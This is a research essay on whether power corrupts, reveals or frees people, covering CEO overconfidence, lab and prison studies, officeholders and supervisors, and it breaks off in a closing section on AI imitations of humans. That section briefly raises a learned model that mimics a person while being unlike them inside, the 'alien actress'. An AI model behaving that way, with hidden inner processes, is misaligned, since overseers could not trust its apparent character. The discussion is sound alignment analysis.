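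Narcissism is a lasting tendency toward self-admiration and a need for attention. It differs from overconfidence, although *The dark and bright sides of hubris* includes research on it among studies of how hubris affects acquisitions. A narcissist may know that a deal is doubtful and want the headlines anyway. In 2007 Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software firms. They judged narcissism by signs such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and the pay gap between the chief executive and the next-highest-paid executive. More narcissistic chief executives made more and larger acquisitions. Their firms had more extreme results, but did no better or worse on average.

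These signs can't establish whether narcissistic chief executives were already narcissists before they got the job. If they were, that would favor selection over any effect of power. A chief executive who dominates the board can get a larger photograph and a larger salary than a weaker one with the same personality, so the measure may partly reflect power. Comparing the same person's interviews before and after the appointment would be more informative, because people can talk about themselves excessively even as middle managers.

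### Powerful chief executives and variable results

Extreme results don't require an extreme personality. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, argue that they follow from one person making the decisions. Everyone makes errors of judgment, and when several executives have to agree, their errors partly cancel out. If n people each make errors with a typical size of s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the typical error of their average judgment is

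s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

When four executives decide together and their errors are unrelated, their typical error is half that of one person deciding alone. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is 79% of that person's error. If the others simply repeat what the chief executive thinks, the correlation is 1 and consulting them does not reduce the error. A powerful chief executive should therefore make more very good and very bad decisions, even if power has not changed her confidence or her taste for risk.

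Adams and colleagues tested this with 336 large American firms between 1992 and 1999. They treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the firm, were the only executive on the board, or held the main titles alone, for example as both chairman and president. They then measured how far each firm's monthly stock returns deviated, in either direction, from what the overall market's returns would predict. The typical deviation was 6.5 percentage points. It was 1.2 points larger under founders and 0.3 points larger where the chief executive was the only executive on the board. Holding several titles made no reliable difference.

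The difference was larger at the extremes. Adams and colleagues combined the three measures and compared the fifth of firms whose chief executives had the most power with the fifth whose chief executives had the least. Average returns varied about twice as much among the firms with the most powerful chief executives, which included both the best and the worst performers.

Founders provide the strongest evidence but also the most debatable. People who start companies are unusual, and firms still run by their founders tend to be young and in fast-changing industries. Adams and colleagues accounted for the firm's age, size and industry, and after further tests concluded that the pattern was consistent with power causing the variability. But they could not account for everything that makes founders different. The result for chief executives who are the only insider on the board is smaller but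 easier to attribute to power, because any kind of person can end up in that position.

Founder-led firms' returns on assets were, on average, about 1.7 percentage points higher than other firms'. Part of this advantage may come from the sample, which includes only firms that were among America's 500 largest in 1998. It would miss founders who gambled and ruined their companies before then. It would also miss some of the worst results of powerful chief executives, so the true difference in variability may be larger than Adams and colleagues found.

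Some powerful executives may also deserve their position. Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, finds that boards are less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives in uncertain times, and that these executives perform better without receiving more pay. Zheng concludes that boards keep them because they are effective, possibly because they share more information with the board and can act quickly. If so, some of their confidence is justified, and a researcher would be wrong to treat all their bold decisions as overconfidence. Boards may also leave power with people who have used it well, which is another reason why power and good results can go together.

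### Whether confidence wins power

Overconfident people might be common at the top because others mistake confidence for ability. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), by Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion and colleagues, reported from six studies that overconfident group members gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. They behaved in ways that made them look competent. People who wanted status more were also more overconfident, which suggests that some overconfidence may serve to impress others.

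A large replication supports that last finding. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) repeated the fifth study as a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results. The more participants wanted status, the more they overrated their performance relative to others. Participants one standard deviation higher in desire for status were, on average, 0.19 standard deviations higher in overconfidence (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28), or 0.31 when desire for status was measured another way (0.22 to 0.39).

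The researchers then tested whether wanting status causes overconfidence by placing people in either a competitive or a cooperative group. Competition made people want status more (0.34), and those who wanted it more were more overconfident (0.38). But competition had no direct effect on overconfidence. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected effect of only about 0.13 standard deviations, which is easy to miss. Wanting status also may not cause overconfidence, and some other trait, such as self-regard, may cause both.

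The replication supports only part of the argument about who becomes a chief executive. It shows that people who want to rise tend to overrate themselves, but it did not repeat the studies in which people gained status by overrating themselves. Status also doesn't always lead to power, though boards choosing a chief executive probably look for someone who seems competent.

This research and the evidence on acquisitions also concern different forms of overconfidence. The replication measured overplacement, while the executives who held their options too long seem to have overestimated their returns. Neither form is stable across tasks, so a manager who wrongly thinks she outperforms her colleagues may still make realistic forecasts about a merger. To show that boards promote the people who will later overpay, researchers would need forecasts that managers made about real projects before they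 were promoted, along with those of the rivals who didn't get the job.

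## Whether power changes people, reveals them or frees them

If boards tend to promote overconfident managers, chief executives may be overconfident even though the job has not changed them. The same doubt applies to a boss who bullies or steals. Power may have changed her, or it may have let her do what she always wanted to do. Three hypotheses compete to explain such cases:

1. Power changes people. It alters what they want or how they see others, so they choose differently even where nobody could ever have punished them.
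2. Power reveals people. It gives the dispositions they already have, good or bad, more influence over what they do.
3. Power frees people. It removes penalties such as dismissal, complaints and disapproval, while they go on wanting and noticing the same things as before.

The idea that power reveals people is easy to confuse with the idea that it frees them, because neither involves a change in character. They lead to different predictions about acts that nobody would have punished. A clerk who is kind by nature risks nothing by being kind to applicants, so she should become kinder as head of the office if promotion reveals her character, but not if it merely frees her.

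Suppose researchers give people $100 each and let them decide, in complete secrecy, how much to pass on to a stranger. The same people do this before they gain power and again a year later. The invented figures below show what each hypothesis predicts, assuming that any change in character is for the worse.

| | Generous people give | Selfish people give |
|---|---|---|
| Before gaining power | $60 | $20 |
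| After, if power changes people | $45 | $5 |
| After, if power reveals people | $75 | $5 |
| After, if power frees people | $60 | $20 |

If power only frees people, they should give as much in secret as they did before, because no penalty was making them give. The freeing hypothesis also predicts that people who gain no power, but learn that nobody can catch them, will start to behave as the powerful do.

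One laboratory experiment on group dishonesty favors the idea that power changes people. Groups decided whether to lie to get extra pay, and members could object. Members with power objected less often than those in a control condition, whether the group was leaning toward lying or toward telling the truth. If power had freed them from social pressure, they should have objected more. The researchers concluded that power had made people identify more strongly with the group.

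### When the same power affects people differently

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh published the best-known evidence for the revealing hypothesis in 2001. They compared communally oriented people, who respond to others' needs without keeping count, with exchange-oriented people, who expect a comparable return for what they give. In one experiment, students sat in either the professor's chair or a visitor's chair in a professor's office and divided a set of tasks between themselves and another student. Among those in the professor's chair, communally oriented students took on more of the work than exchange-oriented students. But students in both chairs had the same control over the tasks, so the experiment tested the effect of thinking about power rather than having it.

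In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested whether the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Some participants in their experiment wrote about a time they had power, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each participant could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a lottery. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and people with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults also linked feeling powerful to more self-interest in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

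Researchers who ignored moral identity would have seen almost no effect of power in that experiment. Such differences may be one reason Zhu and colleagues found an average effect on helping close to zero, with large effects in both directions. They would also fit the observation in *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but doesn't always have bad consequences.

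DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people with a strong moral identity more aware that a decision raised a moral question, and made people with a weak one less aware. If that is right, power partly reveals character, but it also changes what people notice, in a direction that depends on their character. Research on entitlement also suggests that power both changes and reveals people. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that the psychologist Nicole Mead and her colleagues gave people power and found that it increased their sense of entitlement, with the worst effects in those who wanted power most.

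Small experiments on whether a trait changes power's effect are better at detecting reversals than mild differences. An experiment needs about four times as many people to detect that power affects only half the participants as it would to detect the same effect in everyone. If power pushes the two halves equally far in opposite directions, the experiment needs no more people than it would for an ordinary effect. A fluke will often look like a reversal too, so these small experiments can mislead. The experiment by DeCelles and colleagues also relied on the recall task, which in other studies barely changed how powerful people felt.

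Few studies have tried to replicate this work, and a finding on a closely related idea failed to replicate. *Culture and concepts of power* (Torelli and Shavitt, 2010) reported that culture affects whether people associate power with helping others or with personal gain. In a 2021 replication by Parsons and colleagues, people who put more value on ties between equals did not recall using power for others' benefit any more vividly than people who valued them less. This doesn't refute the results on moral identity, but it is a reason to want a large preregistered replication before relying on them.

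Some evidence comes from outside the recall task. In research on couples, being in charge during an argument made self-focused people worse at reading their partner's feelings. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports that, in a study of leaders and an experiment, people with power felt more responsible than people without it when they identified strongly with the group. Together with the experiment on lying for extra pay, this suggests that loyalty can make a leader look after the group's members and also keep quiet about the group's dishonesty.

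Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints*, argue that power makes people focus on themselves, so they follow their own preferences and pay less attention to others. On this view, a corrupt firm is less likely to corrupt an honest executive than an honest trainee, but honest colleagues will have little influence on a dishonest executive. The powerful group members who kept quiet don't fit this well. They may have come to see the group's preference as their own. If so, what power reveals depends partly on whom the powerful person identifies with.

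### Pursuing whatever goal is active

Philosophers and political theorists have long held that power lets people act as they wish because they face fewer obstacles. Guinote disagrees, arguing that power changes people by making them more energetic and more single-minded about their goals. Those goals may come from their own inclinations, but also from the job, the task at hand or a new opportunity. A hospital director with a target for waiting times would pursue it harder than a junior doctor would, whether or not she cared about waiting times before she took the job.

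Guinote's theory differs from approach-inhibition theory in how it treats rewards. Keltner and colleagues tied power to good feelings and the pursuit of pleasure, while Guinote ties it to wanting and working toward a goal, which need not be pleasant. An experiment with monkeys illustrates the difference. While the monkeys were housed separately, the researchers found no differences in their brains' dopamine systems, which are involved in motivation. After the monkeys had lived in groups and formed hierarchies, the dominant ones showed increased dopamine activity. But when the researchers made cocaine available, the subordinates took more of it.

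Because the monkeys were alike beforehand, the difference in their brains probably resulted from their rank, which supports the idea that power changes individuals. The implication for managers is less clear, because a dominant monkey gets its way by threatening others, while a manager depends on rules that other people agree to enforce.

Guinote's theory conflicts with the simplest form of the revealing hypothesis. If power brings out a fixed character, a powerful person should behave more consistently from one situation to the next. If it strengthens whatever goal is active, their behavior should vary more. There is evidence for both. In an experiment Nautilus describes, feeling powerful made people's ratings of their own personality more consistent, and this made them feel more authentic. But in a 2008 experiment by Guinote, people who felt powerful and imagined a social event or a day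 at work listed more activities suited to that occasion.

The consistency result is the weaker of the two as evidence about behavior, because a confident person may describe herself more consistently without acting any differently. Researchers didn't observe people in several real situations in either experiment, and until they do, nobody can tell whether character or circumstances better predict a powerful person's behavior. Sabey's comparison of power to caffeine doesn't settle this, since it could mean that power amplifies lasting traits or the goal of the moment.

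Overbeck and Park found that instructions changed how much attention people in powerful roles paid to subordinates, which favors Guinote's theory. If an institution can redirect its leaders that easily, the targets it sets may matter as much as the people it chooses. But Guinote notes that power doesn't improve performance on tasks people dislike, so a director may ignore a target she thinks is pointless.

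### Oversight and legitimacy

If power works by removing penalties, restoring them should undo its effects. Diana Rus, Daan van Knippenberg and Barbara Wisse tested this in research published in 2012. Powerful leaders served themselves less when they had to justify their decisions. Accountability changed their conduct without changing how much power they had, as the freeing hypothesis predicts. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that power made people more helpful only when others could see what they did.

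Accountability may make people think more carefully as well as fear a penalty, though. A manager who knows on Monday that she must explain a decision on Friday may notice an employee's interests that she would otherwise have missed. To separate the two effects, researchers could tell leaders about the oversight only after they had thought the decision through but before they committed to it. If the leaders still behaved better, fear of a penalty would be the more likely reason.

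Opportunity can also change a person's behavior without changing the person. Giurge and colleagues found that the lucrative fourth option led more leaders to choose selfishly but did not change how they reasoned about moral dilemmas. The leaders' choices had always been anonymous, so the option removed no penalty.

Tobore argues that lack of oversight explains much of the worst abuse, and gives the example of seemingly normal people who enslave foreign maids whose legal papers depend on the employer. Such cases show what some people do when they expect no consequences, but not how common it is, because the many employers in the same position who treat a maid decently don't make the news. Tobore also suggests that a boss may start to feel insulted by jokes she found harmless before she was promoted. That would be a change in her perception, which the removal of penalties can't explain.

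The effect of legitimacy is harder to explain with the freeing hypothesis. In the hypocrisy experiments by Lammers and colleagues, students judged themselves more strictly after recalling illegitimate power. A real leader who seized her position might be careful because she could easily lose it, but these students were only remembering power and had nothing to lose. If this fragile result is sound, the removal of penalties can't explain it.

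### The Stanford prison experiment

The most famous evidence that power changes ordinary people is the Stanford prison experiment. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a university basement and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped on the sixth day. "In only a few days, our guards became sadistic," he later said, according to Global News. The original article described the guards as conforming "naturally" to their role. By 2007 Zimbardo was using the experiment to explain corporate fraud, military torture and genocide, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*.

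Thibault Le Texier examined the archives of the Stanford Prison Experiment and interviewed participants. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), he reports that the experimenters gave the guards precise instructions for treating the prisoners and did not tell the guards that they were subjects too. A guard who thinks he is helping to run a study of prisoners has a reason to be harsh that is unrelated to his power.

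In a recording from Zimbardo's prison experiment, David Jaffe, a student who played the warden, repeatedly urges a guard named John Mark to be tougher, and Mark keeps resisting, according to In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’*. Alex Haslam and colleagues, who analyzed the recording, think the experimenters led the guards to see harshness as serving a worthy cause. But they concede that it would go too far to claim that this leadership caused the brutality, according to the British Psychological Society's *Newly analysed recording challenges Zimbardo’s account of his infamous prison experiment*.

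Even uncoached guards could probably have guessed what Zimbardo hoped to see. In 1975 Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi described the procedure to students who had not taken part, and about four in five worked out the hypothesis. The recall task has the same problem with demand effects, but in Zimbardo's study the effect lasted for days, and the experimenters were in the building.

Zimbardo replied to his critics in 2018 that Jaffe's encouragement was mild compared with the pressure real guards face from their superiors, and that the guards in the experiment had no detailed training in how to do the job. His reply has some merit, since real prisons do have wardens, and some guards seem to have gone further than anyone asked. But he can't make this argument and keep his original claim, because if guards need a warden to urge them on, their cruelty doesn't come from the role alone.

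By Zimbardo's own account, only about a third of the guards were cruel, while others were strict but fair or did small favors for prisoners. This variation fits the idea that power reveals people better than the idea that the role transforms whoever holds it. The advertisement for the experiment may also have attracted unusual people. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed similar advertisements with and without the words "of prison life". The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism and lower on empathy. The comparison can't show what the 1971 volunteers were like, but it weakens the claim that they were typical.

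### The BBC prison study

Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam ran a mock prison in 2001, which the BBC filmed and broadcast. They assigned 15 men to be guards or prisoners and gave the guards better food and quarters, keys, and the means to punish and reward. They told the guards to keep the prison running but not how. Many guards were uncomfortable with their authority, and as a group they never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners grew more united, and on the sixth day they overthrew the guards' regime. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune, which soon faltered. When some participants began planning a much harsher regime, the researchers ended the study early.

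The guards controlled things the prisoners wanted, and most of them used that control timidly, so holding the role was not enough to make people cruel. The men who wanted a harsh regime at the end were planning to take power, not responding to power they already had, so they are better evidence about who seeks power than about what power does to people.

Zimbardo objected that the BBC study was closer to reality television than to science. The cameras matter because guards who expect their families and employers to watch them on television have good reason to be gentle. The freeing hypothesis would explain their restraint as easily as the idea that power doesn't corrupt would. The Stanford guards had the opposite incentive, since the people watching them wanted them to be tough.

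Each study is also little more than a single observation. Guards who share a shift copy and restrain each other, so nine guards in one prison are far from nine independent tests. Neither study included a second prison with different instructions for comparison. The two studies are enough to reject the claim that a guard's role reliably makes ordinary men cruel, but they can't show how often the role has that effect or how much encouragement it takes.

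### One person, three terms of office

Imagine one woman becomes head of a city housing office three times, starting each one-year term with the same memories and character. The office allocates 100 apartments each year. In the first term, auditors read every file and can overturn her decisions. In the second, nobody checks anything, and she knows it. In the third, nobody checks anything, but she believes the auditors are reading every file. For each term, we count how many apartments she gives to friends who don't qualify.

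If the number of apartments is 2 in the term when she is watched, 9 when she knows she is unwatched, and 2 when she wrongly thinks she is watched, the freeing hypothesis explains the results well. The last two terms differ only in what she believes about being caught, so that belief accounts for the difference of seven apartments between them.

Suppose instead that the third number is 6. She holds the same beliefs in the first and third terms, so the difference of four apartments must come from something the auditors do, such as overturning bad decisions, rather than from her fear of them. The timing of the extra apartments would also matter. If she favors her friends at a steady rate from January, the auditors were only stopping her. If she starts out honest and gets worse each month, the lack of correction may be changing her, perhaps because nobody tells her that her friends' cases are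 weak.

If all three numbers are 9, penalties don't affect her behavior. She may have been dishonest all along, so researchers would need to know how she behaved in an earlier job where she could have done favors just as safely. If she did none there, the office has probably changed her. To support the revealing hypothesis, they would need to look at conduct that auditors neither reward nor punish. For example, she may always have been soft-hearted and, in all three terms, spend more evenings helping strangers with their applications than she did before taking office. One such person would be only a hint, because power might make everyone more helpful. The hypothesis also requires cold-hearted people to become less helpful in the same job.

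The result would be different if the auditors, like Jaffe, wanted her to turn away as many families as possible and pressed her whenever she was lenient. She might then refuse more families who deserved an apartment when she was watched than when she knew she was alone, in which case power without oversight would have freed her to be kinder.

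## People who actually gained office or rank

Researchers cannot appoint the same person repeatedly with the same memories each time. Real offices go to people who wanted them and persuaded voters or superiors to grant them, and such people may differ from others before they have any power. Comparing officeholders with other people therefore combines the effect of power with selection, the difference that would exist between the groups even if nobody had taken office.

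Comparing politicians with ordinary people can be a badly misleading way to judge what holding office does to them. In *Selecting the Best of Us?*, Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues (2020) asked 500 people from villages in West Bengal to roll a die 30 times in private, and paid them five rupees for every six they reported. Honest people would report five sixes on average. The 100 ordinary residents reported an average of 10.2. The 195 politicians who had just won their first village council seat, but had not yet taken office, averaged 7.7. The 205 who had already served at least one term averaged 8.5.

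Someone who compared only the experienced politicians with the residents would find that the politicians claimed 1.7 fewer sixes, and might conclude that office makes people honest. The newcomers show why that is wrong. They had not yet held office, so the gap between them and the residents mostly reflects who runs and wins. The total splits into a part for selection and a part for experience:

8.5 − 10.2 = (7.7 − 10.2) + (8.5 − 7.7)

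−1.7 = −2.5 + 0.8

Selection made the politicians look more honest, while experience went with slightly more cheating. Other differences between the groups could have affected both results. Politicians usually did the task in the council office and residents at home or in a shop, and an official setting may encourage honesty. The experienced politicians were different people from the newcomers, and most were leaving office. The elections that brought them in may have attracted less honest candidates. Chaudhuri and colleagues accounted for age, education, land and other differences and still found a gap of about one six, but they acknowledge that settling the question would require following the same people over time.

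### Who gains power

Disagreeable people, meaning those who are selfish, combative and manipulative, gained neither more nor less power than others in two preregistered studies published in 2020. Cameron Anderson, Daron Sharps, Christopher Soto and Oliver John measured people's disagreeableness before their careers began and their power at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people behaved more aggressively, which helped them, but also less generously, which held them back by about as much. Extraverts did gain more power. The studies therefore don't support explaining bad behavior at the top by saying that ruthless people rise more easily.

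Disagreeable people reached powerful positions about as often as anyone else. This counts against both the idea that organizations generally promote bullies and the idea that they keep them out.

The advantage of extraverts also shows why a survey taken at one moment is weak evidence. In 2011 Joris Lammers and colleagues reported that, among 1,561 professionals, those with higher rank were more likely to have been unfaithful to a partner, and that this was as true of women as of men. They argued that power makes people confident of attracting partners. But sociable, confident people may both win promotion and have more affairs, even if rank has no effect on them, and some of the affairs may have come before the promotion. (Diederik Stapel was one of the authors, though Lammers's statement that investigators cleared their joint papers on power would cover this one.)

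The way people gain power can favor decent people or work against them. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could lie to gain the power to divide money. Those who lied were less generous afterwards when the other person had to accept their offer. When the other person could reject the offer, liars offered more, presumably because a rejection would have cost them money. A contest that rewards lying thus puts selfish people in charge, even if power doesn't change them.

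Elections may select better people. *Elections and Embezzlement*, an experiment with 472 groups of citizens in rural Burkina Faso, found that voters tended to choose benevolent candidates. In *Good Politicians*, Gulzar and Khan (2023) found that more ordinary citizens in Pakistan ran for office when the researchers stressed the chance to help others than when they stressed respect and status. Something similar may partly explain why the newcomers in West Bengal were honest, since a council seat there paid only 1,000 rupees a month, little more than participants earned in one 90-minute session.

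### Winning or losing by a few votes

The result of a close election is nearly random. If one candidate gets 5,010 votes and another gets 4,990, a bus breaking down on the way to the polls could have reversed the result. Over many such elections, the winners and runners-up should be about equally ambitious, honest and rich beforehand, so any later difference between them should come from having won or lost. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in the later outcome at the point where a candidate's lead crosses zero.

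All candidates for state office in India must disclose their assets. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used these disclosures to compare winners with runners-up. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5% a year faster, and the difference held in close elections. At 4% a year, a winner who starts with the same assets as the runner-up is about 22% richer after five years. The advantage was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers. In a 2012 draft, Fisman and colleagues estimated that ministers' assets grew as much as 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of losing candidates.

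The close elections make it likely that holding office caused the enrichment, but they don't show that it changed anyone's character. Even if both candidates were willing to take bribes from the start, only the winner would get the chance. Fisman and colleagues interpret their results as rent-seeking, which means using a position to extract money without producing anything in return, and a person can do that without any change in morals.

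Some of the gain may not involve wrongdoing. Berg (2020), in *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*, found that winning a seat in the Swedish parliament also pays, mostly because the official salary is relatively high. Losing can also contribute to the gap between winners and losers. In the Indian draft, winning mainly benefited incumbents, because the assets of incumbents who lost grew slowly.

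Other gains are plainly corrupt but still depend on the opportunities that office provides. Bastos, who studies the private returns to being a mayor in Brazil, describes a mayor convicted of illicit enrichment for constructing a public building on land he owned and leased to the municipality. A dishonest rival who had lost the election could not have done this.

The Indian comparison may miss some of the worst cases, because measuring growth in wealth requires two disclosures and so leaves out people who never ran again. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) later found that disclosure rules made incumbents 13 percentage points more likely to leave politics. Those who stayed were more likely to win, which suggests that voters thought better of them. If the incumbents who left had the most to hide, the 3 to 5% estimate is too low.

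In a 2016 study, Daniel Enemark, Clark Gibson, Mathew McCubbins and Brigitte Seim tested whether holding office changes people by comparing Zambian politicians who had narrowly won a previous election with others who had narrowly lost. Both groups played behavioral games that measured reciprocity, the norm of treating people as they have treated you. For example, someone who follows this norm returns more money to a partner who has trusted him with more. The politicians who had held office followed the norm more closely than those who had lost.

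This is some of the best evidence that holding office changes behavior. Officeholders paid more attention to what others had done for them, which is not the change that people who say power corrupts would expect. But reciprocity isn't the same as kindness. A politician who always returns favors will help the contractor who paid for her campaign as well as the villagers who voted for her. Enemark and his colleagues count the corrupt exchange of public resources for private wealth among the dealings that depend on reciprocity.

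The comparison also can't separate the effect of winning from the effect of losing. A candidate who narrowly loses may become bitter and less inclined to repay anyone, which would produce the same gap. Schaerer and colleagues found the equivalent flaw in most laboratory experiments, which lack a neutral group. The closest thing to a neutral group here would be people who considered running but didn't, and they wouldn't be comparable with the candidates.

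It is also unclear whether power itself caused the change. In a laboratory experiment, Drazen and Ozbay found that elected leaders showed more concern for others than appointed leaders did, which they explain as reciprocity toward the people who chose them. Zambian politicians may likewise have become more reciprocal because voters had trusted them with a job, or because politics consists of trading favors. An official who was simply appointed might not change in this way.

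### Employees who became supervisors

Most people who gain power are promoted rather than elected, so researchers can't compare narrow winners with narrow losers. The next best method is to measure the same people before and after their promotion. This rules out lasting differences between people as an explanation, but not changes that would have happened anyway, such as those that come with age. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, therefore compared employees who became supervisors with employees who didn't. They used two national surveys, each of which measured personality three times, and matched the groups on age, sex, education, pay and five broad personality traits at the start.

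The researchers expected promotion to raise conscientiousness (the tendency to be organized, dependable and hardworking) and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). The effect sizes measure how much the new supervisors had changed relative to the others by the end of the study.

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Time between surveys | about 10 years | 4 years |
| New supervisors | 90 | 431 |
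| Matched employees | 161 | 818 |
| Effect on conscientiousness (d) | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Effect on emotional stability (d) | 0.10, could be chance | -0.02, could be chance |

If the groups started at the same level, a randomly chosen new supervisor would rate herself as more conscientious than a randomly chosen colleague about 60% of the time after 20 years in the American survey, and 53% after eight years in the Australian one. These changes are small. In the American survey, both traits rose when Li's team used the number of people supervised instead of only whether someone was a supervisor.

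Workload seems to explain why new supervisors in the Australian data became more conscientious. They increasingly said that they had to work fast and didn't have enough time to do everything (d = 0.27). Once Li and colleagues accounted for this, becoming a supervisor no longer predicted a rise in conscientiousness. If so, control over other people has little to do with the change, and an employee who got twice the work and no staff would change in much the same way. But the researchers tracked workload and conscientiousness over the same years, so people who were becoming more conscientious may have taken on more work.

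The participants rated themselves, so a new supervisor may have felt obliged to describe herself as organized. Li's team reply that she would then also claim to be calm under pressure, and supervisors didn't. This is reasonable but not decisive, because being organized sounds more like a job requirement than not being moody does. The team also checked whether people became more conscientious first and were promoted later, and found no sign of it.

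A more serious problem is that the comparison includes only people who were still supervisors at the third survey. It leaves out anyone who became a supervisor, grew careless or tyrannical, and lost the post before then. Those who remained were the people the job suited, so promotion may look better for character than it is.

Agreeableness is the trait most relevant to the idea that power makes people callous. Li's team made no prediction about it, and they report that conscientiousness was the only one of the five traits to rise. That is mild evidence against a large drop in agreeableness. But the Australian survey could easily have missed a drop of 0.1, and bosses who have become less pleasant may not notice the change in themselves.

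### Good days and bad days

Surveys taken four or ten years apart miss changes that last less than a week. In diary studies, people answer short questions every day, so researchers can compare each person's good and bad days, which rules out selection as an explanation.

*Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, by Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues, added random assignment to this method. In this workplace experiment, mentioned earlier, managers did an exercise about power on five of ten workdays. On those days they behaved more abusively toward colleagues and thought that colleagues were ruder to them. Leaders who had behaved badly also felt less competent, respected and independent, and had trouble relaxing after work, which Foulk compares to a hangover.

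Agreeable leaders were far less likely to become abusive, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mean Bosses Make Themselves Miserable, Too*. Disagreeable people may therefore handle the feeling of power worse, though they reach it about as often as others, according to the 14-year studies by Anderson and his colleagues. Foulk's team suggest promoting agreeable people, which seems sensible, though the protection seen over ten days may not last for ten years.

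The evidence comes from the leaders' own reports. An exercise about power may make a manager notice, or admit to, a sharp remark that she would otherwise have forgotten. If she reports that colleagues were rude to her, she may have become touchier, or they may have been responding to her own rudeness. Asking the colleagues to keep diaries too, without telling them on which days she did the power exercise, would help to separate these possibilities.

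Other diary studies had more mixed results. In one that sampled the general American population, people felt more responsible at moments when they felt more powerful. Another followed 103 pairs of employees and coworkers and linked swings in felt power to better perspective-taking and larger contributions to the team, but also to frustration and exhaustion. Switching between being a boss and a subordinate may improve perspective-taking by reminding people what each role is like.

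Insecurity may also make managers abusive. Among 126 managers in Chinese banks, who filled in 1,058 daily surveys, worry about losing their jobs was associated with a stronger need for power, which was associated with more abuse of their staff. Managers may therefore lash out on days when they feel most powerful and also on days when they are most afraid. The study didn't manipulate the managers' worries, so a bad day at the bank could have caused both the worry and the abuse.

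*Cleansing My Abuse* reports two diary studies in which supervisors who had behaved abusively felt guilty and then showed their staff more consideration and gave them more structure. This gives some reason to doubt that a supervisor who snaps at staff once a week will end up doing it every day. If guilt regularly leads supervisors to correct their behavior, even many abusive days might not produce a lasting change. But no diary study has run long enough to show whether the guilt fades after years in charge.

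### Agreement and conflict with the laboratory

The daily experiment with managers agrees best with the laboratory results. But like many laboratory experiments, it changed only how powerful the managers felt, so it is less independent confirmation than its workplace setting makes it seem.

The results on money agree for a better reason, which is that opportunity explains much of the behavior in both cases. Bendahan's leaders took more when they had a more lucrative option, and Indian politicians gained more if they were ministers or held office in a more corrupt state. In West Bengal, experienced politicians cheated a little more than newcomers but condemned nepotism and petty bribery just as much. Similarly, Bendahan's leaders took money that they had said a responsible leader should leave alone.

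The clearest conflict is over how power affects people's regard for others. Approach-inhibition theory suggests that officeholders will treat others as means to their own ends and that supervisors will follow their impulses. Instead, Zambian politicians became more careful to repay others, and new supervisors described themselves as more orderly and dependable. Both results fit Tost's argument that real positions constantly remind people of their obligations. Students who play manager for half an hour lack those reminders, because they have no backlog of work and won't need anyone's help next month.

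Several famous experiments also reported larger effects, of 0.7 or more after a few minutes, while years of supervising other people were associated with changes of 0.12 and 0.37. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but remembering power for a few minutes is unlikely to change people more than having it for years.

Oversight may explain part of the disagreement among these studies. Bendahan's leaders chose anonymously and never had to answer to their followers. Nearly all the supervisors in the two surveys had bosses, and the Zambian politicians would have to ask voters for another term. People in such positions have good reason to repay favors and keep their work in order, regardless of how power affects their desire to do so.

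## What a human imitation would carry over

The supervisors and politicians in these studies had bodies, moods, bills to pay, and bosses or voters to satisfy. A human imitation in the same job would lack some of these, so it might not show the effects of power that depend on them. The effects it showed would depend on how its builders copied the human.

### Copying a brain or copying behavior

An emulation copies the workings of a particular brain, which its builders scan in enough detail to run as a program. A learned imitation copies behavior. Its builders train a model on records of what people wrote and chose until it can predict what they would write or choose next. No one has built a human emulation, so all the evidence on imitations comes from learned models.

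An emulation of a person's brain and a learned imitation of that person could act alike in familiar situations and differently in new ones. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post that favors building AI by imitation, points out that an emulation would use the same brain for new tasks as for old ones, while a learned imitation might not use the same process for both. The post discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of such an imitation to an alien actress, who may predict a person's every move without being anything like that person inside. It suggests training the model on recordings of brain activity as well as behavior, and using older and older recordings as training goes on. The model would then have to learn how the brain arrives at a choice instead of reading off a choice already made.

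*Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting volunteers in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other files, and training a model on what they type in response. In the discussion that follows, the proposer argues that the model would only need to predict people in situations it will actually face. If its job is to identify suspicious videos, it doesn't need to predict how the volunteers would behave if they were in charge of espionage. That is a sensible way to limit the task, but a builder who later put this model in charge of an intelligence agency would be relying on guesses about how the volunteers would behave in power, which nobody had observed.

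### Which effects of power would survive

An effect of power is copied if the same process produces it in both the human and the imitation. It is simulated if the imitation only behaves as though that process were at work, and absent if neither happens. The table shows what to expect for five ways power might change behavior.

| Route | Emulation | Learned imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Copied, if the scan captures it | Simulated, as far as it shows in words and choices |
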